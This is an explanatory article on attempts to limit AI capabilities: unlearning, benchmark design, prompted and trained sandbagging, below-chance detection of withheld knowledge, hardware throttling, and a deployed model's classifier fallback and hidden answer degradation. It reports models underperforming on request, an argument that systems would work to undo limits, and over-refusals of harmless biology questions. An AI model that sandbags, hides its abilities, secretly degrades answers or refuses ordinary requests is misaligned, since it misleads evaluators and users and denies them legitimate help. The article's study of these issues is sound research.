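# Whether an AI model's capabilities can be deliberately limited, and what the failed attempts show

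## What it means to limit a model's capability

A capability limit is a deliberate intervention that makes an AI model less able to do something. Throttling, the broadest kind, lowers a model's performance overall or on a whole class of requests. Other limits target a single dangerous field, such as the biology of pathogens or the writing of attack software, and should leave the model's other skills alone. Developers want these narrower limits because much technical knowledge is dual-use. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Without a working limit, a developer has to release both the useful and the dangerous capabilities or withhold both.

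Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so developers have to infer it from a model's answers. Judging a capability limit is difficult mostly because bad answers can come from a model that lacks the skill or from one that has it but doesn't show it.

### How a model comes by its skills

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* (2025) have 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of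 general text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a further stage used 50 billion more, with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. A model picks up grammar, chemistry and programming as its predictions improve, without developers writing any of these skills into it.

Developers then fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that year's international assessment of the field, reports that gains in capability come increasingly from refinement after the initial training. So limiting the pretraining text does not by itself determine what the finished model can do.

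Training on a text about any subject can change any of a model's weights, so knowledge of many subjects ends up spread over the same weights. How much this overlap matters depends on the skill. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes a method for removing single skills from a one-billion-weight Llama model. Removing translation left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, at about 11, while removing language generation raised it to about 51. *SCALPEL* attributes the increase to language generation being a broad skill that relies on circuitry many other skills share. An ordinary model has no separate module for a sensitive field that could be switched off, so Roland and colleagues add a small one for each such field before training begins and steer that field's text into it.

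### Where a developer can intervene

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on what they call capability control, sorts interventions by where they act. A developer can change the training data, for instance by removing texts on a subject before pretraining. A developer can change the weights, either by training the model to refuse certain requests or by using a method that goes by the disputed name of unlearning. Or the developer can leave the model as it is and put controls around the deployed system: a separate program that blocks some requests and answers, standing instructions, or rules about which tools the model may use.

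Each of these methods fails in its own way. Filtering the data works only if the developer finds nearly all the texts that teach the skill, and mistakes are expensive because fixing them means training the model again. Changing the weights often works even with an incomplete set of examples, but further training can reverse the change. Controls around the system can be very strict (a program can deny a model all access to a bank account), but they don't stop someone who has a copy of the weights from running the model without those controls. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that developers should combine the methods. Developers have begun to do so. The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes them combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage.

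Developers usually pursue such limits as part of alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues want to make capability limits a separate goal. An aligned model has to consider the context of a request, because an explanation that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. A capability limit, as Siddiqui and colleagues define it, applies in every context. Detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, for example, would be off limits to everyone, whatever reason they gave.

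They argue that even a perfectly aligned model needs a hard limit on dangerous skills, because attacks target the context-sensitive judgement it would otherwise rely on to use them responsibly, and that judgement can fail. That seems a good reason to treat alignment and capability control as distinct goals, though it doesn't show how to limit a model. They grant that the two share many methods and that the prohibition is often imperfect in practice. They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment. They point to models that refuse harmless requests, but they ran no experiment to check the conjecture.

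Their definition of capability control covers boundaries on permissible behaviour, so a filter on the model's answers counts even when the skill behind the filter is fully intact. Whether the model has become less able is a narrower question.

### Three ways to score 25%

Suppose a model takes a pathogen biology exam with four options per question. It scored 65% before the developer limited it, and now it scores 25%. That is the chance level, the score expected from guessing when the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

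The skill may be absent. The model guesses, and a quarter of the guesses are right.

The skill may be suppressed, meaning that something in the altered weights keeps the model from reaching the answer. Much of what the model learned is still there, and brief fine-tuning restores its earlier score.

Or the model may be withholding the skill. It could answer correctly today, with no change to its weights, under a different instruction or with a filter out of the way. (The word implies no motive. The model may simply be following an order to do badly.)

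The score alone cannot distinguish between these, or even between guessing and a fixed habit, because a model that answers D to every question also gets about 25%. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that came close to doing this after being trained towards lower scores.

Occasionally a score is so low that it reveals a model is withholding what it knows. Gan and colleagues also asked leading commercial models to answer at a stated fraction of their ability. Claude Opus 5 normally got about 97% of a four-option test right, but scored 1.2% when asked for 20%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model needed some information about which answers were right to miss nearly every question.

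Clinicians have long looked for scores below chance to catch patients who feign an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this test to three small language models that were explicitly told to underperform. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. Across twelve combinations of model and subject, with 500 questions in each, no score fell significantly below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, complied by mostly answering E or F, regardless of which answer was correct. But when Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely option, one of them dropped to 2.4% in economics, so at least that model could avoid correct answers, even though the vaguer instruction hadn't made it do so. A score at chance is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. A score far below chance is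 strong but not conclusive evidence that the knowledge remains, since Cacioli notes that quirks in how a model produces its answer could have the same effect.

That leaves suppression and absence, which no exam on the unmodified model can reliably separate. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast suppression with removal, and by removal they mean that nobody can draw the skill out again. As a standard for experiments this asks too much. Given enough text and computing power, a person can teach a subject to a model that never encountered it, and Roland and colleagues accordingly expect partial recovery even from models whose developers kept the subject out of the training data. A comparison of costs is easier to test:

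- A limit *suppresses* a skill if the model stops showing it but bringing it back is cheaper than teaching it anew.
- A limit *removes* a skill if bringing it back costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Under these definitions, suppression varies by how much effort it takes to recover the capability. Withholding takes the least effort to undo, since a new prompt is enough. As recovery gets harder, suppression gradually becomes removal.

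Some researchers doubt that anyone can remove a capability from a large model. They argue that knowledge in such a model is so diffuse and interconnected that cutting out a hazardous skill will always damage general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that making a skill harder to recover is worthwhile in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited means. This is a reasonable defense of strong suppression, but it doesn't show that removal is possible.

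### The usual instruments

To measure a dangerous skill, researchers need a test they can publish without revealing hazardous information. Most work on limiting models' capabilities relies on the test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a later paper on unlearning. The questions cover knowledge closely related to hazardous information, such as which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

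Li and colleagues tested whether the nearby knowledge tracks the hazardous knowledge. While writing the exam, they had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after an attempt to remove their knowledge of the subject. This supports using WMDP as a stand-in for more sensitive exam questions, but it is little evidence of how useful a model would be to someone in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues stress that WMDP's biology section tests factual knowledge, and that real misuse may require other abilities, such as operating tools or reading images.

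O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model with no knowledge of biology can score well above the 25% expected by chance on the WMDP biology questions, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. An evaluator could mistake such test-taking tricks for knowledge that survived the limit. For their own measurements, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

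A limit that ruins the whole model will also lower its WMDP score, so researchers test the model's other abilities too. They usually use MMLU, the test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its multiple-choice questions, which students collected by hand from free online sources, cover 57 subjects across the humanities, the social sciences and the hard sciences. Researchers hope the WMDP score will fall towards the level of random guessing while the MMLU score stays the same. Collateral damage is any loss of skill that the limit should have spared.

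MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, so it can hide large losses in a few of them. The unlearning method of Li and colleagues lowered one model's overall MMLU score by only a point or two, but its scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targets, dropped steeply. This was partly due to the choice of training material. Unlearning methods generally use a forget set of material to erase and a retain set of material to keep. Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from research papers. They also prepared a retain set of harmless biology, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text because training on related material tended to restore the erased knowledge. As a result, nothing in the retain set distinguished harmless virology from hazardous virology. O'Brien and colleagues address the averaging problem by reporting MMLU scores for ordinary school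 and college biology separately from the 53 subjects that contain no biology.

Exams before and after a limit is applied don't show whether the skill is suppressed or gone. To find out, researchers use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the limited model on the forbidden subject and measure how fast the skill returns. In one version, they fix the amount of training and measure how much of the skill returns. Roland and colleagues use about half a million tokens, which they say represents an attacker with limited resources. O'Brien and colleagues use 305 million, some six hundred times as many, so the two experiments test different degrees of durability. In the other version, researchers fix the level of skill and measure the computation needed to reach it, as *DETER* (2026) does for a method that suppresses a subject repeatedly during pretraining. Either result is most informative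 when compared with the same measurement for a model that never learned the subject.

Skills can also return by accident when a customer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) therefore retrains its models on examples of the unwanted behaviour and on reasoning exercises. It requires that the behaviour is gone, that it stays gone after the retraining, and that the model keeps its general ability. The paper studies bad behaviours rather than skills, but the same three criteria suit capability limits well.

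### Would the system itself resist?

An older doubt about capability limits concerns the system's incentives. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to improve itself and to get around whatever prevents it. A limit therefore puts the system in conflict with its developers, and if they have no other safeguard, they depend entirely on the limit holding. Theorists who argue this way want developers to address the incentive first by shaping the system's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, has recommended capability limits only as a supplement to alignment.

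Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits as a backstop for cases where alignment fails, but the incentive argument implies that in those cases the system would be working to undo them. The argument applies only if the system has goals that outlast a single answer and some means of acting on the limit, such as access to its own weights or to a training run. Its force also depends on the kind of limit. A system can stop withholding a skill at any moment, but to regain a removed one it would have to find the material and carry out the training, as a human attacker would.

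Most experiments on capability limits test whether a limit holds against people who try to get around it, either by rewording a request or by downloading the model's weights and fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone downstream can modify such a model in any way they like.

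## Turning a model's overall performance down to a chosen level

Gan and colleagues tried to lower a model's performance to scores they had chosen in advance, and on a multiple-choice test they hit those scores quite precisely. On those questions, however, the limited model did not fail in the way a naturally weaker model does.

### A standard for believable weakness

Gan and colleagues throttled Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about four billion weights, and used a real weak model, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from the same family, as the standard for comparison. They set three criteria. The throttled model should score close to the requested fraction of its original score. It should start failing hard questions before easy ones, as the small model does. And its mistakes on questions it used to get right should resemble the small model's.

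To check all three, they assembled a test called CapLadder with 1,985 items. It has 495 mathematics problems, 499 programming problems, 492 four-option multiple-choice questions and 499 tool calls. In a tool call, the model has to write a structured instruction for another program, giving the name of a function and the values to pass to it. The team generated the tool calls itself and took everything else from public datasets.

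The second criterion requires a difficulty rating for each item. Six Qwen models of different sizes answered every item at two settings each, giving twelve respondents, and the team fitted a standard formula from educational testing to the results. A respondent of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), where b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a respondent is right half the time, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong respondents from weak ones. Twelve respondents are few for such a fit, so the team used the ratings only to sort items into easy, medium and hard. They also left out items without a usable rating, such as those that every respondent solved, which removed about a third of the multiple-choice questions.

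### Asking a model to do worse

The easiest way to lower a model's performance to a chosen level is to tell it to in the prompt. Gan and colleagues added a clause to each multiple-choice question telling the model to answer about P% of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, and to treat this as a hard requirement. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the results of their own method, a trained dial.

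| Requested share of normal score | Target for Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B, asked | Claude Opus 5, asked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked | Qwen3.5-4B, dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | – | 90.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 72% | about 90% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 54% | about 90% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 36% | 89.6% | 22.4% | 12.8% | about 36% |
| 30% | 27% | – | 5.2% | 1.2% | – |
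| 20% | 18% | – | 1.2% | – | 23.7% |

Qwen3.5-4B hardly responded to the request. Gan and colleagues report that it missed the target by 42 to 47 points on average, although its misses on the three requests they list average closer to 36. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed near their maximum scores for requests down to 60%, then fell well below the target for lower ones. A plausible explanation, which the team didn't test, is that the models got each question separately, so they couldn't keep track of their score. Whatever leads a model to answer one question wrongly would then lead it to do the same on most of the others.

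The wording of the request made a large difference. GPT-5.6 still scored about 97% when told to imitate a much weaker language model or to go with its first instinct. Its score fell to 32% when it was told to answer as a beginner who frequently gets things wrong, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four answer letters. The same instruction lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score only from 90.2% to 83.5%. So a persona can lower a score a lot, but a developer can't predict by how much.

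Researchers who want to simulate pupils, for instance to try out exam questions, have run into the same problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to read short texts and answer questions as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader would, and told them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades four to six averaged between 66% and 69%, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing scored 37.8%, but the spread of its individual scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

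Describing a weak student in more detail doesn't seem to help. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, gave three models 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American university admission test, along with descriptions of five students who ranged from near-expert to struggling. Accuracy stayed between 96.8% and 100% whichever description the models received. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment with more than 20 models in which highly capable ones were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge. GPT-5.6's fall to 32% is an exception, probably because the beginner prompt demanded frequent mistakes, whereas the fifth-grader prompt only allowed them.

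Both teams got lower scores once they set the limits themselves instead of relying on the model to do it. Balog and Bakken limited how many facts the model could extract from each text and made it answer from those facts alone, which brought its results closer to the pupils'. An and colleagues gave each imagined student a probability of knowing each piece of algebra and used random draws to decide whether the student would get a question right. The model only wrote an explanation to match. Scores then ranged from 44.1% for the weakest student to 85.2% for the strongest. Both methods are good ways to simulate a pupil, but neither reduces the model's own skill.

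Even when a prompt lowers a model's score, the model's mistakes can differ from those a real learner would make. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cites Hayakawa and Saggion's earlier finding that prompts meant to weaken models made them worse at a reading test for language learners without reliably reproducing the learners' errors.

In Cacioli's experiments on small models, Llama-3-8B responded to prompts to underperform by drifting towards E and F on ten-option questions. To test whether this came from the way the test's writers had ordered the options, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options of 2,000 questions so that every answer text moved to a new letter. The model chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, which suggests that the original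 ordering was not the cause. When the correct answer was at E, the model got 72.1% right, nearly twice its normal 38%. When it was at A, the model got 4.3% right.

Cacioli had also committed in advance to a stricter test, which required the model to give the same letter to the same question before and after the rotation more than half the time. It did so only 37.3% of the time, which Cacioli reports as ambiguous. The model therefore preferred E across its answers as a whole, but a question's content still had some influence on which letter it chose.

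More explicit instructions can make a model rely more on the shortcut of choosing the same answer position regardless of the question. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six wordings on two Llama models. A vague request for poor performance lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 38.4% to 29.9%, and the model still did better on questions it could normally answer. Told to identify the most likely answer and then choose a different one, it chose option I on 99.9% of the questions, and also when the prompt contained no question. Both models have only eight billion weights. Larger models can evidently follow such an instruction, since Claude Opus 5 could hardly have scored 1.2% otherwise.

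### A dial trained on a weaker model's answers

Gan and colleagues tried two methods that don't depend on the model following an instruction. The first was raising the model's temperature, which makes its choice of each token more random and so should produce more mistakes. At a temperature of 2.0, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by at most about 13 points. The second was adding random noise to all the weights. Small amounts changed accuracy by less than a point, and somewhat larger amounts wrecked the model, with no usable setting in between.

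Their own method trains Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the answers that Qwen3-1.7B gave on CapLadder. The training leaves the original weights alone and produces an adapter, a small set of extra numbers to add to them. Write W for the table of weights in one part of the model. The adapter is the product of two thin tables, B and A, which multiply out to a table the size of W. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would hold 16 million numbers, whereas B and A together would hold 256,000 at the thickness of 32 that the team chose. The throttled model uses

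W + αBA

in place of W, and α is the dial. At α = 0 the original model is back. At α = 1 the adapter acts at the strength it had in training, and higher values exaggerate whatever it learned.

To calibrate α, the team measured accuracy on half of the multiple-choice questions at a range of settings. Accuracy was 88.7% at both 0 and 0.5, then fell to 82.6% at 1, 67.6% at 1.5 and 49.8% at 2. They used this curve to choose a setting for each target and tested it on the other half of the questions. They set α to about 1.4 for a target of 80% of the original score and about 1.9 for a target of 60%. Both results were within three points of the target.

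The average miss was about two points. Gan and colleagues give a more exact figure, but they describe it as an average over two targets in one place and over three in another, so the decimal is unreliable. The result for 40% also deserves less weight, because it needed a setting beyond the range where they had measured the curve.

They arrived at this method after others had failed. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded for scoring near the target, but the score moved by two points at most. Earning the reward required wrong answers to some questions the model could solve, and it never produced the right mix during training. An and colleagues describe a method called PS² that resembles the dial more closely. It blends the outputs of a strong model with those of a weak one trained to make mistakes, and it kept simulated students in the right order of ability where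 prompting mixed them up.

### Where the lost points went

The dial meets the first criterion. For the second, Gan and colleagues compared the two models at a setting where they scored about the same, 75.3% for the throttled model and 73.4% for the small one. The small model got only 15% of the hard questions right, while the throttled model got 41%. Their overall scores were similar because the throttled model missed more easy and medium questions. Its losses followed difficulty somewhat more closely than random losses of the same size would, but much less closely than the small model's.

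The throttled model answered D unusually often. At that same setting, it chose D for 46% of the questions, while the small model gave no letter more than about 28% of the time. When the throttled model's accuracy was down to 50%, it chose D 74% of the time. At the deepest settings, D made up as much as 97% of its wrong answers to questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Just before answering, a model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible letter, and with randomness switched off it gives the letter with the highest logit. Gan and colleagues recorded the four logits with the adapter off and with it on. At α = 0.5, the adapter raised the logit for D by 1.14 on average and lowered the others by 0.2 to 0.4.

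Suppose the original model scored B, the correct answer, at 6.0 and D at 5.2. Adding 1.14 to D raises it to about 6.3, so the model now answers D. If B had led by 9.0 to 4.0, the same addition would not have changed the answer. The measurements fit this account. The original model's top two letters were 1.07 apart on average where the answer changed, and 4.99 apart where it stayed the same. Turning the dial further increases the addition, which changes the answers to questions on which the original model was more certain.

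The team then removed the push. They averaged the change in each letter's logit over half of the questions and subtracted these four averages from the logits on every question in the other half. At α = 2, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, and the share of D answers fell from 70% to 13%. The original model scored 89.4% on these questions, so a constant correction, with no retraining, recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. That part of the throttling is very shallow suppression. The remaining 16 points could reflect real damage or deeper suppression, and telling these apart would take something like a relearning test.

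Another check separated the letter from the text beside it. When the team shuffled the answer texts and left the letters in place, the throttled model still answered D to 66.5% of the questions. (D is always the last option in the list, so the bias could belong to the position as much as to the letter.)

Gan and colleagues think that training settles on one letter because this is the easiest way to lower the score. A small change to the weights can raise a single logit, which changes the answer to every question where the top options were close. They ruled out several other explanations. The small model's own answers were spread fairly evenly over the letters, so the throttled model hadn't copied a preference from it. Two Llama models given the same training settled on A, so the answer key wasn't the cause. Thinner and thicker adapters behaved alike, and penalties for uneven use of the letters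 only moved the preference to a different letter. When the team replaced the small model's answers with a near-even mix of wrong answers from a strong model, the adapter still settled on D.

None of this is visible in a single answer. Two annotators sorted 740 transcripts by type of error, such as a wrong method or a misunderstood question, without knowing which system wrote each one. On the multiple-choice questions, the throttled model and the small model had nearly the same mix of errors. Counting how often each answer letter appears tells them apart immediately, as it would have for Cacioli's Llama. But whoever throttles a model can apply the same subtraction before releasing it. This hides most of the excess D answers and still leaves the score well below the original, so an even spread of letters is weak evidence that a model hasn't been throttled.

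### The score of a model that always answers D

At its deepest settings, the dial bottomed out at 23.7%. Gan and colleagues give a short formula that explains the number. Let p(A) be the share of questions whose correct answer is A, let q(A) be the share to which the model answers A, and likewise for the other letters. If the model's choice of letter has nothing to do with which option is correct, its expected score is

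p(A)q(A) + p(B)q(B) + p(C)q(C) + p(D)q(D).

A model that always answers D has q(D) = 1 and q = 0 for the other options, so its score is p(D), the share of questions for which D is correct. In CapLadder's multiple-choice section this is 23.7%. The model would get the same score however many answers it knew. A model that guesses evenly has q = 0.25 for every option, and since the four values of p add up to one, it scores 25%.

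The formula is a weighted average of the four p values, so a strategy that ignores the correct answer can't expect to score below the smallest of them. In this section that is 23.7%, the share of questions whose correct answer is D. The dial therefore couldn't lower the score to 20% of the original, or about 18%. To score that low, the model would have to recognise correct answers and avoid them.

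The floor also helps in interpreting the scores of the commercial models, which answered 250 questions. Claude Opus 5's score of 22.4% is slightly below the floor, but that is 56 correct answers where always answering D would be expected to get about 59, and chance easily produces a gap of three. Its score of 1.2% is only three correct answers, which chance doesn't produce, so it is a sign of hidden knowledge. Scores lowered with the dial don't show this sign because they bottom out at the floor, even though four subtractions can bring the hidden knowledge back.

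### Tool calls and other tests

The dial imitated a weaker model more closely on tool calls, which have no answer letter to favour. When the throttled Qwen model got a call wrong that the original had got right, the mistake was a wrong value 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the small model. Gan and colleagues put the difference between the two sets of errors at 0.09, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The throttled model also lost the harder calls first. But the dial was less precise on tool calls, and missed the chosen level by an average of 7 points on the four-billion-weight model and 8 points on a larger one.

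The team reports this result only for Qwen. They tried to repeat it with Llama-3.1-8B, but the small Llama model that served as its teacher got just 5.4% of the tool calls right, which left almost no skill to imitate. Even at its lightest setting, the dial lowered performance too far. In programming, the throttled model often kept writing until it reached the length limit, so part of the drop in its score came from unfinished answers. Neither mathematics nor programming, which together make up half of the test's subjects, gave a clean enough curve for the team to report, so the dial has not been shown to deliver a chosen score in either.

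A setting calibrated on one test also didn't carry over to others. Gan and colleagues took the value of α that gave 60% of the original score on their multiple-choice questions and applied it to two public tests, BFCL for tool calls and BigCodeBench for programming. The model scored 17.4 points above the target on the first and 11.1 above it on the second. (They excluded two other public tests because of measurement problems.) Recalibrating α for each test might work, but they didn't try it. A developer who wanted a model to be 60% as capable in general would need a calibrated test for every kind of work users might give it.

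The trained models had at most nine billion weights, and the team trained each version only once, so a second run could give different results. The team only prompted the much larger commercial models, so it is unknown whether training a model of that size to perform at a chosen level would make it default to a single answer letter.

### Slowing the chip instead

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) uses "throttle" in a different sense. It proposes circuits that slow down the graphics processor on which a model runs, without changing the model's weights or knowledge.

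Others had already proposed chips that restrict their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses processors that limit or stop computation when no valid licence is present. Ma and colleagues also worry about a model that misbehaves on a chip its operator is entitled to use. They put the controls in hardware that no software can address, because such a model might be able to tamper with software safeguards.

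The controls act on the processor's memory system, and different ones suit different stages of a model's work. While a model reads a prompt, the processor handles many tokens together and often reuses data from a fast on-chip store called the L2 cache. Cutting this cache to an eighth of its size lowered reading speed by 80% and barely affected writing speed. While the model writes its answer one token at a time, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond lowered writing speed by 80% and barely affected reading speed. Limiting how often the cache can respond cut reading speed by 66%, and limiting how many sections of a smaller shared memory can work at once cut it by 63%.

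Each control switches within one clock cycle, and reading speed settled at its new level within about 80,000 cycles, well under a millisecond. Six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics software, mostly slowed far less than the language models. These results come from a simulated Nvidia A100, a processor common in data centres. Nobody has built the circuits into a real one, and Ma and colleagues leave open how to detect the misbehaviour that should trigger the controls.

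A model slowed by 80% takes five times as long to do the same work, but it would get the same score as before on an exam without a time limit. Ma and colleagues still describe this as control over capability, because they define capability as a combination of output quality and speed. The definition is reasonable for a model that is breaking into a computer network, since every extra hour gives the defenders time to respond. It fits less well when the danger lies in a single answer, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, which are just as dangerous if they take five minutes to write instead of one.

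Ma and colleagues also point out that an operator could maintain the original speed on a throttled chip by switching to a weaker model. The answers would then be worse, but only because a different model produced them.

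## Limiting a deployed model by request or by user

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Both run on the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests. Fable has extra safeguards that hand some requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This withholds Fable's dangerous skills without suppressing or removing them.

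### Sending some requests to a weaker model

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for certain subjects. In its launch post, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). The cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a small detector called a probe reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags something, a language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it.

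In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then answers in Fable's place, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to the fallback.

Anthropic made the safeguards broad on purpose. It used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain this was enough, so Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity classifiers also cover work with both offensive and defensive uses. They block ProgramBench, a coding test in which a model must recreate a program from its compiled form, so Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable on it.

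Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The average is a poor guide to how often a biologist would trigger them. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes Fable refusing a user's request to "Tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, couldn't get a reply even to "hello", and suspected that the biology in his chat history was the reason. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though Fable answered it normally by the time the article appeared.

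Anthropic also varies the limits by user. Its partners get Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. One set of weights can thus serve at least three levels of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that the company kept the two-name arrangement for the next version.

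Since the skills stay in the weights, the limit depends on the classifiers and on keeping the weights secret. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also thinks a highly sophisticated state group that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biology skills without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

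### A limit that users couldn't see

Fable launched with one more safeguard, aimed at people building frontier AI models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage that described it, but a reader copied the original into Hacker News' *System Card* thread on launch day. It covered requests such as building the software that runs pretraining, linking large numbers of processors for training, and designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but less well than it could, and the user wouldn't be told. (Futurism described this as quietly moving users to less powerful models, which the original text explicitly rules out.)

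The passage named three methods as examples. The developer can modify the prompt before it reaches the model, or add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's internal computation in a chosen direction. The third method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes adapters like the one Gan and colleagues used for their dial. Anthropic did not specify which of these it had applied to Fable.

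In the model welfare section of its system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress that Anthropic was tracking.

Anthropic said the limit was meant to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, the company also cited national security, saying that foreign adversaries should not get ahead of the United States in frontier chips and language models.

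*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that gives a separate justification for the secrecy. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and catch fewer harmless requests. It estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

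This reasoning has some merit, because a refusal gives a determined adversary feedback. But hiding the limit also keeps that feedback from everyone else, and critics objected within hours.

Some critics worried that the limits would hinder research. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would get worse at the AI part of work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Fable's filters were already catching its work on running models on graphics processors. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Goldman (2026) collected several of these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

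Others worried that nobody outside the company could benchmark the model properly. An academic who tests Fable on AI engineering tasks and gets poor answers can't tell how much of the low score is due to a lack of skill and how much is due to the safeguard.

The loss of trust probably mattered most. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy gave support to the claim that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolies. Users had no way of knowing whether their own requests were among the estimated 0.03%, so the low figure offers little reassurance.

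Anthropic gave way late on June 10, the day after the launch. It apologised and announced that requests flagged as frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The restriction itself stayed, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether.

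### How far performance fell

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much the hidden limit lowered Fable's performance on AI development. Anthropic estimated how many requests the limit would affect, but that doesn't show how much worse the answers became.

The visible fallback is easier to judge because the user gets Opus 4.8 when it triggers. The gap between that model and Mythos 5 gives a rough idea of how much capability is lost. The table shows results from Anthropic's system card for the unrestricted model, the public version and the fallback model.

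| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 46.1% | – | 40.0% |
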